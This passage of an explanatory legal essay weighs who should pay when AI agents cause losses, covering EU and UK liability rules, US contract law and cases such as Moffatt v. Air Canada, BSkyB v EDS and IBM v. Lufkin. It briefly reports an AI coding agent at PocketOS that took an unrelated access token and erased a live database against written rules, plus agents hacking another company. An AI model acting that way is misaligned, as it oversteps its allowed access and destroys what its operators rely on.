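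The Directive can cover some of a person's losses but not others. Suppose a defective agent makes a self-employed photographer's laptop overheat, destroying the laptop and the pictures a client had ordered. If the photographer also used the laptop at home, the Directive covers the laptop but not the pictures.

The Directive also would not make an agent's vendor pay when the agent simply loses its user's money. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses.

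The EU deliberately left businesses out because it wanted to protect natural persons. It excluded professional data partly to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A large company can negotiate or insure instead, but a small firm may be no better informed about AI than a consumer. Business clients may still benefit indirectly, since a vendor that fixes an agent to avoid consumers' claims will often fix it for companies too. Member states must also publish appeal judgments under the Directive, from which a client might learn that its agent has a known defect.

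Many countries are late in writing the Directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026. Late in the summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament voted on its bill on 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that it passed. But Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive does not normally bind private companies until national law implements it, so an injured Austrian may have to rely on the old rules for a while. Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, but the rest of the United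 Kingdom need not, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier to obtain the presumptions. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

### Proposals to go further

The European Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have been more useful to businesses. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims by companies, for any damage that national law already compensated. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be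 held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison works well for an AI product that injures somebody, but less well for an agent that buys the wrong stock for a shop. If a charger failed to charge, its maker would not be strictly liable for a shop's lost sales.

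US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and allow claims against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill counts financial injury as harm and restricts developers' use of contract terms to limit their liability, so it addresses two of the problems that defeat the distributor elsewhere. But the sponsors were mainly concerned with people, especially children harmed by chatbots, and it is less clear that a company could sue. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

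Some scholars think legislators need to change much less. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses economic analysis to argue that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs specific refinements rather than a new system. For example, courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient.

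As one refinement, Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which would favour clients quite strongly. American law generally distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where a product departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is at fault. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while a design claim usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Under Herbosch's proposal, a vendor could be liable for an agent that had learned from bad data even if the vendor had chosen the data carefully.

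This would not solve the distributor's problem. The duplicates were in its own stock records, not in the data used to train the model, and its loss would still be purely financial. Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to use AI, such as a driver who opts for an autonomous car, from people exposed to it without their knowledge, such as a hospital patient. The distributor is more like the driver, which weakens its claim to special protection.

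### Uses that nobody foresaw

Companies use the same general-purpose model to write advertisements, check medical scans and order stock. Its developer can fairly object that it can't anticipate every use, let alone test for each one.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce largely accepts this objection. It thinks a model developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. It also thinks that, with so many possible uses, it may be hard to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, which discusses the Taskforce's draft, describes a case in which someone uses a model for an unforeseeable purpose and no company further down the chain has tested it sufficiently. A sensible reason not to hold the developer liable in that case is that the firm that chooses the use is usually the one that can test it under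 realistic conditions.

The developer of a narrow application is in a different position. The Taskforce's example is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman, its developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot.

The distributor's vendor looks much more like the maker of the radiology tool than like the model developer. It sold an agent for purchasing, and any seller of such an agent can foresee that it may buy the wrong things. The vendor may not have foreseen the exact series of mistakes that produced the bad weekend, but the Taskforce does not seem to require that. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous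 acts unless acts "of the kind in question" were unforeseeable. Similarly, under European Union product rules, a manufacturer that designs something able to behave unexpectedly remains liable for the harm this causes. The objection is weaker even for a model developer that advertises its model for running purchasing agents, because it has invited that use.

The Taskforce's position may be hard on vendors. A&O Shearman describe application developers as the "squeezed middle", liable to their clients but unable to pass the cost up to the model developer. A vendor of AI agents may also be a start-up with less money than its clients. If a $6 million judgment bankrupts the vendor, the distributor will recover only part of the money, and the vendor's other clients will lose their supplier.

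### What this means for the distributor

A rule that makes the vendor pay can still leave the distributor with part of the loss. Courts in England can reduce damages if the claimant was partly at fault, and the Taskforce gives the example of a user who fails to intervene when errors first appear. Suppose a court ignored the caps but cut the award by 40% because the distributor's staff had stopped reviewing orders and its records contained duplicates. The vendor would pay $3.6 million and the distributor would bear $2.4 million. That is well below the $4.1 million the distributor bears under the contracts, but large enough to give it a reason to have someone check the orders on Saturday.

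Under current law, the distributor is unlikely to get this result. Strict product liability does not cover its loss, and it has no contract with the model developer. An American court might hold the integrator to a professional standard, but the integrator's $1.5 million cap would probably still apply.

To move the loss to the vendor, a legislature would have to let companies sue over purely financial harm and stop vendors from capping what they owe. The vendor would then charge more. With a 1% yearly chance of the same $6 million loss and the same 40% reduction, its expected cost would rise from $4,000 a year under the old cap to $36,000. The vendor could lower that cost, and the distributor's, by building the spending limit into the agent.

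## The view that the organisation using the agent should pay

On this view, the distributor should bear its own $6 million loss and compensate any outsider its agent harmed. It decided to let software do its purchasing, gave the agent access to its ordering system, saved money on buyers, and could have switched the agent off on Saturday morning. If a human buyer had ordered $9 million of unwanted goods, nobody would expect the recruitment agency to pay for them.

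The strongest argument for this view is that the client grants the agent's permissions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the coding agent at PocketOS hit a login problem, took an access token for the company's cloud account from a file unrelated to its task, and used it to erase the volume holding the live database in about nine seconds. The agent broke PocketOS's written safety rules but never exceeded the access available to it, and Brinsa argues that access usually determines how much damage is possible. The cloud provider's system also carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation, so people who want sellers to pay can cite the same accident.

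The case is even stronger when an outsider suffers the loss. A customer may not know whether a clerk or an agent answered an email, and has no contract with the agent's vendor. If replacing clerks with software reduced what the distributor owed its customers, it would have a reason to automate the work most likely to harm them. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that people generally "should not be able to obtain a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

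### Tool, employee or duty

Lawyers can reach the client by three routes, which lead to different results.

If the agent is a tool, its acts are the client's own acts. Orders placed by the client's software therefore bind the client, but if faulty software injures somebody, the client normally pays only if it was careless in choosing the software, setting it up or watching it.

Employers are in nearly the opposite position. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays when an employee carelessly harms someone in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the employee well. But an employee's orders bind the employer only if the employee had authority to place them, or the employer made it look that way. If a supplier knows that an employee may spend at most $50,000, it can't hold the employer to that employee's $3 million order. A client might therefore prefer its agent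 to count as an employee when it buys something, and as a tool when it hurts someone.

The third route is a non-delegable duty. The client can hire someone else to do the work, but it remains responsible for whether the work is done with proper care.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement rejects vicarious liability for what an AI does. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another person's tort, and an AI is not a legal person, as Mandagere explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the person who committed the tort must be liable too. A client can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an agent, as Whittaker notes. Vicarious liability for an AI's actions might become possible if Parliament made some AI systems legal persons, a possibility the Law Commission raised in a discussion paper,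 according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Taskforce accepts that AI can lead to a breach of a non-delegable duty, a point it added in the final text, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). Its example is an NHS trust that uses another company's AI tool to diagnose patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care that the trust has taken responsibility for providing. Similar duties apply to employers, who must provide a safe system of work, and to organisations whose operations create dangers on the highway. The distributor might owe compensation on this basis if it let an agent plan forklift routes and a worker got hurt, but its unwanted stock has little to do with such duties.

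An organisation using an agent can also be negligent itself. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists ways professionals might go wrong, including a poor choice of tool, too little testing and weak supervision. Professionals may also be at risk if they avoid AI. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's suggestion that a solicitor could be negligent for not telling a client that AI might help review a large volume of documents.

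### When a mistaken order binds the client

American law has had rules for automated buying since 1999, when the Uniform Law Commission published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Nearly every state has adopted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. That covers a simple reordering program and an AI agent. The drafters noted in their commentary that AI might one day let such programs act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition with that in mind.

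Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other. Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version, which applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The distributor therefore can't cancel its orders merely because nobody at the company knew about them.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, supports the same result. A comment in it treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's position is the same as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

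Section 10 of the 1999 Act lets a party avoid the effect of an error in two situations. In the first, the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, only one of them followed it, and the other would have caught the error by following it too. The party that followed the procedure can then avoid the error's effect. Suppose the distributor and a supplier had agreed to confirm every order above $50,000 by a second message. If the distributor's system sent that message and the supplier never checked it against the order, the distributor might be able to get out of a garbled order. The other situation covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program and gets no chance to correct it, so it doesn't help a company whose own program made the mistake.

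Outside those two situations, the ordinary law of mistake applies. American courts usually hold a business to a contract it made through its own mistake. They may release the business if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and made the deal materially worse for the business, and if the business had not taken on the risk of that mistake. The business must also show either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. English law is narrower and broadly requires that the mistake was about the contract's terms and that the other side knew of it.

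A buyer that orders 40,000 cases instead of 400 by mistake has a good argument for being released from the order, because a supplier that knows the customer may realise something is wrong. But the argument is poor if the order accurately records a foolish decision, because buyers ordinarily take the risk of misjudging what they need.

It is harder to say what a supplier had reason to know if its own software accepted the order. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court dealt with programs that had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trader that had profited from them sued. Most of the judges looked at what the trader's programmer knew or believed, because the programs did only what people had written them to do. They found that the programmer had not known of a mistake, and ruled against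 the exchange. This test works for a supplier whose program accepts every order below a fixed size, but much less well for one using an AI agent, because no programmer decided how the agent would respond to a strange order.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A much-discussed Canadian ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns information that a company's software gives its customers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced bereavement fares. According to its reply, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, but the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

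Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He thought it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when it was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

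Rivers still had to find that Air Canada had been careless, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not discuss how it had built or tested the chatbot. If a wrong answer is enough to show carelessness, the client's liability is close to automatic. A higher court might want more evidence of carelessness, especially if the company could show that it had tested its chatbot carefully.

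The ruling is a small-claims decision on written evidence, and it does not bind other courts. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the case does not show how a court would treat a modern AI agent. The airline also relied on its standard terms without filing them, which left open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. In a message to other law academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Sookman's reading seems fair, and it makes the case useful, because Rivers needed no new theory of AI to reject the airline's argument.

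### Ferguson's objection to "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar point at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to Brinsa, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he is chairman. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails showed it following instructions. His account does not fully fit the case of PocketOS, whose agent broke its instructions.

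Ferguson's remarks give this view only limited support. He was talking mainly about the companies that make AI. His remarks came after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Zweifel-Keegan extends the argument to businesses that use agents, and thinks they will need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. But Ferguson was stating an enforcement policy, which courts do not have to follow. The FTC protects consumers and competition, and does not normally decide which of two businesses should bear a loss.

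Ferguson's earlier position on Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, more directly supports the view that the client should pay. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC took action against the tool's provider. The FTC set its order aside in December 2025, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it. Applied to agents, this reasoning would often put responsibility on the business that chose the unlawful use. It would not excuse a vendor that made false claims about its product, and on the day he dissented over Rytr, Ferguson supported a case of that kind against another AI company, DoNotPay.

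Some laws are harder to apply to agents. Law professor Paul Ohm warned a Senate subcommittee that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, according to Zweifel-Keegan. A company whose agent breaks into another firm's system on its own may not have intended that. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports experts' concern that American law may not cover rogue agents. But a California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

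### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody meant to do, and Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If the law stayed the same, a company could escape some liability by handing the work to a program.

Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people behind the program met an objective standard, such as reasonable care. The law sometimes protects people who cause harm unintentionally, partly because stricter rules might frighten them out of speaking or acting freely. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened.

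Supporters of this view compare a business using an AI agent to a principal, the person an ordinary agent acts for. Principals are responsible for their agents' contracts and some of their torts, and can also be liable for training or supervising an agent badly.

The comparison leaves open whether an organisation that took reasonable care should still pay for its agent's mistakes. Suppose the distributor tested and supervised its agent properly, but the agent still sent a customer a false delivery date that no careful clerk would have sent. The distributor pays if it is treated like an employer, because the agent's conduct fell below the standard for a clerk, but not if the test is whether the distributor itself took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin's language fits both answers, and they allow for negligence in some settings and strict liability in others.

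They also don't want the client to pay for everything. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, give the companies that design AI models extensive duties, including testing, filters and updates, so a client's lawyer could also quote the essay against the vendor.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal and developed strategies. They would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the agent a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay would attribute the agent's conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users. This challenges the idea that the client is the natural person to blame, since an agent's strategy may depend more on its training than on what the client asked for.

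Shruti Rajagopalan raises a more practical difficulty in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent can act with no identifiable human responsible for it. This is a serious problem when the agent is anonymous and on the internet, but it matters much less for the distributor, which has an address and a bank account.

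### Faults the client could not see

The obvious objection is that the client may pay for somebody else's mistake. The distributor, for instance, had no say in the vendor's change of model. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports the same complaint from the Medical Protection Society, which warns that British doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes, such as a tool missing a lung tumour on an X-ray. The society wants the law to treat AI tools as products, so that patients can more easily hold manufacturers responsible.

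Supporters of the client view reply that the client pays first but may not bear the final cost. The patient sues the hospital, which the patient can identify, and the hospital then recovers the money from the developer. Mills & Reeve confirm that an organisation liable under a non-delegable duty may seek a contribution from the party at fault. The victim doesn't have to argue about which company in the chain made the mistake, because the businesses that have the contracts and logs can settle that among themselves.

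The reply is convincing for the patient but only partly convincing for the hospital. If a client owes an outsider $3 million and its vendor's liability is capped at $400,000, the client will bear most of the cost even if the vendor was entirely at fault. A&O Shearman put deployers in the "squeezed middle" along with application developers.

The client's control also shrinks as agents become more capable. A company that sets a general goal and lets the agent work out the rest, instead of approving every order, controls little beyond the agent's permissions and the off switch. Pinsent Masons report the Taskforce's view that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for the harm it causes. The case for making the client pay is therefore strongest where permissions alone could have prevented the loss, and weaker where the agent caused harm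 using access it plainly needed.

### The distributor's orders

The client view fits this example well. A spending limit would have prevented most of the loss, and the distributor knew, or could have found out, how much its agent could spend.

The distributor may still avoid paying for some of the orders. Suppose $3 million of the $9 million came from a $30,000 order that the agent sent to one manufacturer 100 times in an hour, and the manufacturer's sales clerk noticed the repetition but shipped everything. An American court might well release the distributor from the 99 repeats. If the remaining goods still resold for a third of their cost, the total loss would fall from $6 million to about $4 million. The other suppliers received orders of a normal size and had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the distributor would have to pay them.

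The client view gives nearly the same answer as the contract view for the remaining loss. The two caps let the distributor recover at most $1.9 million, so it would bear about $2.1 million itself.

The two views differ more when the agent harms someone outside those contracts. If the agent had carelessly promised a small retailer 2,000 heaters by Friday, and the retailer had turned down another supplier as a result, the retailer could sue the distributor without knowing which model wrote the message. The vendor's liability cap would not reduce the retailer's claim.

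## Whether a supplier can be held to its sales promises

The two caps leave the distributor to bear $4.1 million of the loss. A client in that position may recover more if it can prove that the supplier lied to win the contract. Suppose the vendor's salesperson had said the agent could handle 80% of the distributor's orders without supervision, knowing this was untrue. Whether the distributor could then recover more would depend on which country's law applies and what the contract says about sales talk.

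Two failed software projects show how much it matters whether a supplier can be held to its sales promises. In England, a client ended up with £318 million after a judge found that the supplier had lied about its schedule. A jury in Texas also found that a supplier had lied, in that case about its product, but the client lost its entire $21 million judgment on appeal.

### BSkyB v EDS

In 2000 the broadcaster BSkyB (Sky) was losing customers and wanted a new system to manage its dealings with them. It chose Electronic Data Systems (EDS), an IT services company that Hewlett-Packard later bought, over the consulting firm PwC. News reports differ on the contract price. SCL's *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), which cites the judgment by paragraph, gives a baseline budget of £47.6 million and a figure of £54 million in EDS's bid. The system was due to go live in July 2001. Sky eventually took over the integration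 work itself, and said it did not have the full system until March 2006, at a cost of about £265 million.

The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million, but Sky claimed £709 million. Sky accused EDS of fraud on five subjects: the staff available, the time needed, the cost, the technology and the working methods. In January 2010, Mr Justice Ramsey upheld only the allegation about time.

Ramsey read EDS's bid as promising a date and also as stating that EDS had properly analysed how long the work would take and believed on reasonable grounds that it could finish on time. Those last two are statements about the present, so they can be false when they are made. He found that nobody at EDS had worked out what had to happen before the system went live, in what order, or how many people it would take. Joe Galloway, the managing director who led the bid, had started from the date Sky wanted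 and made the plan fit. Deeth Williams Wall's *Case Comment BSkyB Ltd & Anor v HP Enterprise Services UK Ltd* (2010) quotes Ramsey's finding that Galloway knew the date was "a marketing/sales ploy for the client".

The project cost more than five times its budget, but Sky's allegation about cost failed because EDS had followed a proper process to reach its estimate. Sky's allegation about staff also failed. EDS had claimed in writing to "have the resources", and Ramsey took this to mean only that it could find suitable people when the project needed them. A supplier can therefore be badly wrong without being dishonest, and Sky won only on the one subject where it could show that EDS had no honest basis for what it said.

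Galloway also lied to the court. He claimed a business degree from a college in the US Virgin Islands that was really a website selling certificates, and Sky's barrister obtained the same degree for his dog. Deeth Williams Wall, a Canadian law firm, thinks Ramsey would probably not have found fraud without this perjury. That may go too far, because Ramsey also had internal emails and testimony from colleagues who had objected to Galloway's dates, but few clients can expect to have evidence this strong.

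The finding of fraud let BSkyB claim more than the £30 million cap on EDS's liability. The cap covered breach of contract and negligent misstatement, but according to Mondaq's *The BSkyB and EDS Litigation*, everyone in the case agreed that it could not apply to deceit. Deeth Williams Wall reports that Ramsey valued the losses from EDS's breaches of contract at £16.3 million and £48.8 million. The cap would have cut that £65.1 million total to £30 million.

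Sky could claim damages for deceit to cover what it had lost by choosing EDS instead of PwC. SCL reported at the time that Ramsey first ordered an interim payment of £200 million, due on 17 February 2010. Sky later said the interim payments totalled £270 million. The two companies settled in June for £318 million, which included those payments, legal costs and interest (Pinsent Masons (2010) quote Sky's statement in full).

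Mondaq points out that once Sky had proved deceit, it no longer mattered for that claim whether Sky had contributed to the failure by changing its requirements or neglecting its own tasks. The same rule would help the distributor, whose own staff and records contributed to its loss.

Sky spent about £49 million on the case. In a later judgment, *BSkyB Limited v HP Enterprise Services UK Limited*, Ramsey (2010) awarded it only 85% of its costs because it had lost on so many of its allegations. A company that has lost $6 million could bring a much simpler case, but it would still have to decide whether the chance of proving fraud was worth the expense.

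### IBM v. Lufkin

Lufkin Industries, a Texas company that made machinery for the energy industry, decided in 2009 to replace its business software. It wanted a ready-made system that it could install quickly and cheaply. IBM recommended its Express Solution, a package built on SAP's software. *International Business Machines Corporation v. Lufkin Industries, LLC*, Boyd's 2019 opinion for the Texas Supreme Court, describes these events in the light most favourable to Lufkin, as judges do when reviewing a jury's verdict.

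IBM said the package would take four to six months to install and would meet 80% of Lufkin's requirements without enhancements. Its representatives repeated the 80% figure at a demonstration in September 2009. They knew that IBM had designed the package for much smaller businesses and that Lufkin would need extensive, costly changes. IBM hoped to win the sale and then work out how to provide what Lufkin needed.

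Lufkin signed in March 2010, and from November the system failed one test run after another. Each time, IBM said it would work if Lufkin was patient. Lufkin agreed to nine change requests that delayed the project and raised the price, and eventually paid IBM just under $13 million, about twice the original figure. On 1 January 2012 Lufkin switched off its old system and found it could not use the new one to invoice customers, track orders or calculate its payroll. Other consultants charged $7.5 million to fix the new system.

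The jury found IBM liable on every claim, and the trial judge awarded Lufkin $21 million for fraudulent inducement, which means using a lie to get someone to sign a contract. An intermediate appeal court cut that by about $3.5 million, and the Texas Supreme Court then took away the rest. By that stage IBM no longer disputed that it had knowingly misrepresented what it could provide. Its defense was based on two clauses in the statement of work, in which Lufkin said it was not relying on any representation that the contract did not specify, such as those about completion dates, charges or results.

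Lufkin replied that the contract did specify the 80% claim, because the section listing the enhancements IBM would develop said only "None". Boyd disagreed, reasoning that the entry meant at most that the parties had not yet agreed on any enhancements. Other clauses provided for them to discuss enhancements later, and Lufkin's own chief financial officer had testified that everyone expected some customisation.

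Lufkin had also won an alternative award of $6 million for "string-along fraud", its term for the false assurances that led it to sign the change requests. The court rejected this claim too. Each change request became part of the statement of work, so by signing it Lufkin repeated that it was not relying on anything IBM had said. The result is harsh for a client that had already spent too much to start again, and it could affect companies that buy AI agents by subscription. If each renewal repeats the original terms, the client may give up its right to rely on anything the vendor told it during the year.

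Lufkin kept its claim for breach of contract. The jury had found a breach but awarded nothing for it, possibly because the trial judge had told the jurors not to compensate the same loss twice. The Supreme Court held that Lufkin had proved some loss but not the amount, and ordered a new trial on breach and damages. Lufkin had evidence that it paid $12,983,736 for services worth $2.3 million. At a new trial, Lufkin would have to show which promises in the contract IBM broke, and the contract did not promise the 80% figure.

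### Entire-agreement and non-reliance clauses

EDS and IBM both had clauses meant to keep sales talk out of court, but the clauses did different things.

Under an entire-agreement clause, which American lawyers often call a merger clause, the signed documents are the whole contract, so the client can't argue that a claim made in a sales meeting became a contractual promise. But the clause leaves open whether the seller made the claim and whether the client believed it.

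A non-reliance clause goes further, because a claim for misrepresentation requires reliance, and a client that signs the clause may give up that part of its case.

In both England and Texas, a plain entire-agreement clause does not by itself stop a customer from suing over false statements the supplier made before the contract. EDS's clause said that the contract replaced any previous "discussions, correspondence, representations or agreement", and EDS used it to resist Sky's claim for negligent misrepresentation, according to Bartier Perry's *BSkyB v EDS*. Ramsey held that the earlier statements were not part of the contract, but EDS had still made them, and Sky could rely on them in a claim outside the contract. Boyd notes that in Texas a merger clause alone does not prevent a claim for fraudulent inducement.

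The two legal systems differ over non-reliance clauses. In Texas a clear one can defeat a claim even when the seller lied. Before enforcing it, the court asks whether:

- the parties negotiated the terms, and in doing so discussed the subject now in dispute
- the client had a lawyer
- the parties dealt at arm's length
- they were knowledgeable in business
- the wording was clear.

Lufkin objected that the disclaimers were standard wording nobody had negotiated, and that it knew little about business software. The court rejected both objections. Lufkin had negotiated other terms and did not claim that the disclaimers were closed to negotiation, and its general knowledge of business was enough. A court would probably rule the same way against a company that bought an AI agent, even if nobody on its staff could tell a good test of the agent from a bad one.

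In England a non-reliance clause can defeat a claim that the seller was careless, but under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 the seller must usually show that the clause was reasonable. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce one in *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), where a landlord had given a tenant a misleading answer about asbestos. A non-reliance clause never protects a seller from its own fraud. If Lufkin had proved the same facts under English law, the clause would probably not have protected IBM.

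The Texan rule is defensible because a client that cares about the 80% figure can ask for it in the contract, and should be wary if the seller refuses. The rule also discourages clients from claiming fraud after every failed project to avoid a liability cap. But it works badly for the clients that most need protection, because a client that believes a lie sees no reason to get it in writing. The clause therefore helps dishonest sellers more than honest ones.

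New York falls between the two. Its courts generally enforce a disclaimer that names the subject of the lie, except when the lie concerns facts that only the seller could have known. A seller's unpublished test results seem to fit that exception.

### Zimmer Biomet and other recent disputes

A New York court may soon have to apply some of these rules to a large software project. In September 2025 the medical device company Zimmer Biomet sued its integrator, Deloitte, for at least $172 million over a new SAP system. Loeb & Loeb (2025), Zimmer Biomet's lawyers, say Deloitte falsely claimed to have the skills, experience, methods and tools to deliver the system on time and on budget with little customisation. Zimmer Biomet alleges it paid $94 million in fees and received a heavily customised system full of defects. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

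On 7 November 2025, Deloitte asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Zimmer Biomet had not given proper notice of the alleged breach, and that a private contract between two companies is not the "consumer-oriented" conduct that New York's deceptive practices law covers, according to *Deloitte asks court to throw out $172M Zimmer lawsuit* in Becker's. The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the request.

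UpperEdge's *Deloitte's Defense Unfolds* interprets the filings as an attempt to limit the dispute to the contract's terms, since Deloitte says that Zimmer Biomet approved each phase and raised no objections in time. UpperEdge sells negotiating advice to software buyers, so it has a reason to find the contract one-sided. It reports that the 2021 work order was for $63 million, that about $50 million of that was due on fixed dates regardless of what Deloitte had finished, and that the order set no minimum qualifications for Deloitte's staff. If that is right, Zimmer Biomet may find it hard to base a contract claim on the team's inexperience, and what Deloitte said about the team before the signing becomes more important.

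Under New York law, some of those statements support a fraud claim better than others. The Commercial Division Blog (2025) describes a judge rejecting a fraud claim because it identified no specific false statement of present fact. A client cannot turn a broken promise into fraud merely by alleging that the other side never meant to keep it. A statement that Deloitte already had certain tools is about the present, so a court can compare it with what Deloitte had at the time, while a statement that it would finish on budget looks more like a promise.

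Federal judges sort sales statements in a similar way. In *PC Connection v. IBM* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire let a client's fraud claims over a software project proceed only in part. The client had to detail each claim, rely on "actionable statements" and do more than restate its breach-of-contract case. The court dismissed the client's negligence claim entirely.

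In April 2026 a Catholic health system sued a San Francisco healthcare technology company over a service agreement projected to be worth $32 million. The health system alleges that the company broke its promise to combine the system's data on one platform (Ferrarin, 2026, *Health System Says AI Co. Botched $32M Software Project*). Although the headline calls the supplier an AI company, the complaint is about a failed data project, a kind of dispute courts have handled for decades. The case is little help in predicting how a court would treat an agent that worked and then did something harmful.

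### The FTC's cases on AI advertising

The FTC can act against a misleading advertisement without proving that the seller knew it was false. It also expects sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. A non-reliance clause gives the seller little protection against the FTC, because the agency is not a party to the contract.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which advertised software that could hold long sales calls in place of human staff. The complaint alleged that the company misled small businesses and would-be entrepreneurs, some of whom lost as much as $250,000. But much of the complaint concerned promises about buyers' earnings and refunds, so the case offers only limited guidance on claims about what an agent can do.

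Also in 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time when tested on general text, barely better than chance, because its makers had trained it on academic writing. In an earlier case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

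These cases apply a stricter standard to sellers than the law of fraud does. But a client can't sue under the FTC's statute. State laws that allow private claims may exclude disputes between businesses, and Deloitte argues that New York's does. An FTC case may still help a client by revealing test results that show what the seller knew.

### What an agent's seller is really claiming

Suppose the distributor's vendor had made its sale with a demonstration, an advertisement for "autonomous purchasing" and a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks that lets buyers compare AI systems. No leading decision settles how a court should treat such claims about an agent, but the software cases suggest what the arguments would be.

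A demonstration is partly a statement of fact, because the supplier is telling the client that the software on the screen is the product and is doing the work. If an employee was secretly typing the agent's replies, that statement was false, and whoever arranged the demonstration knew it.

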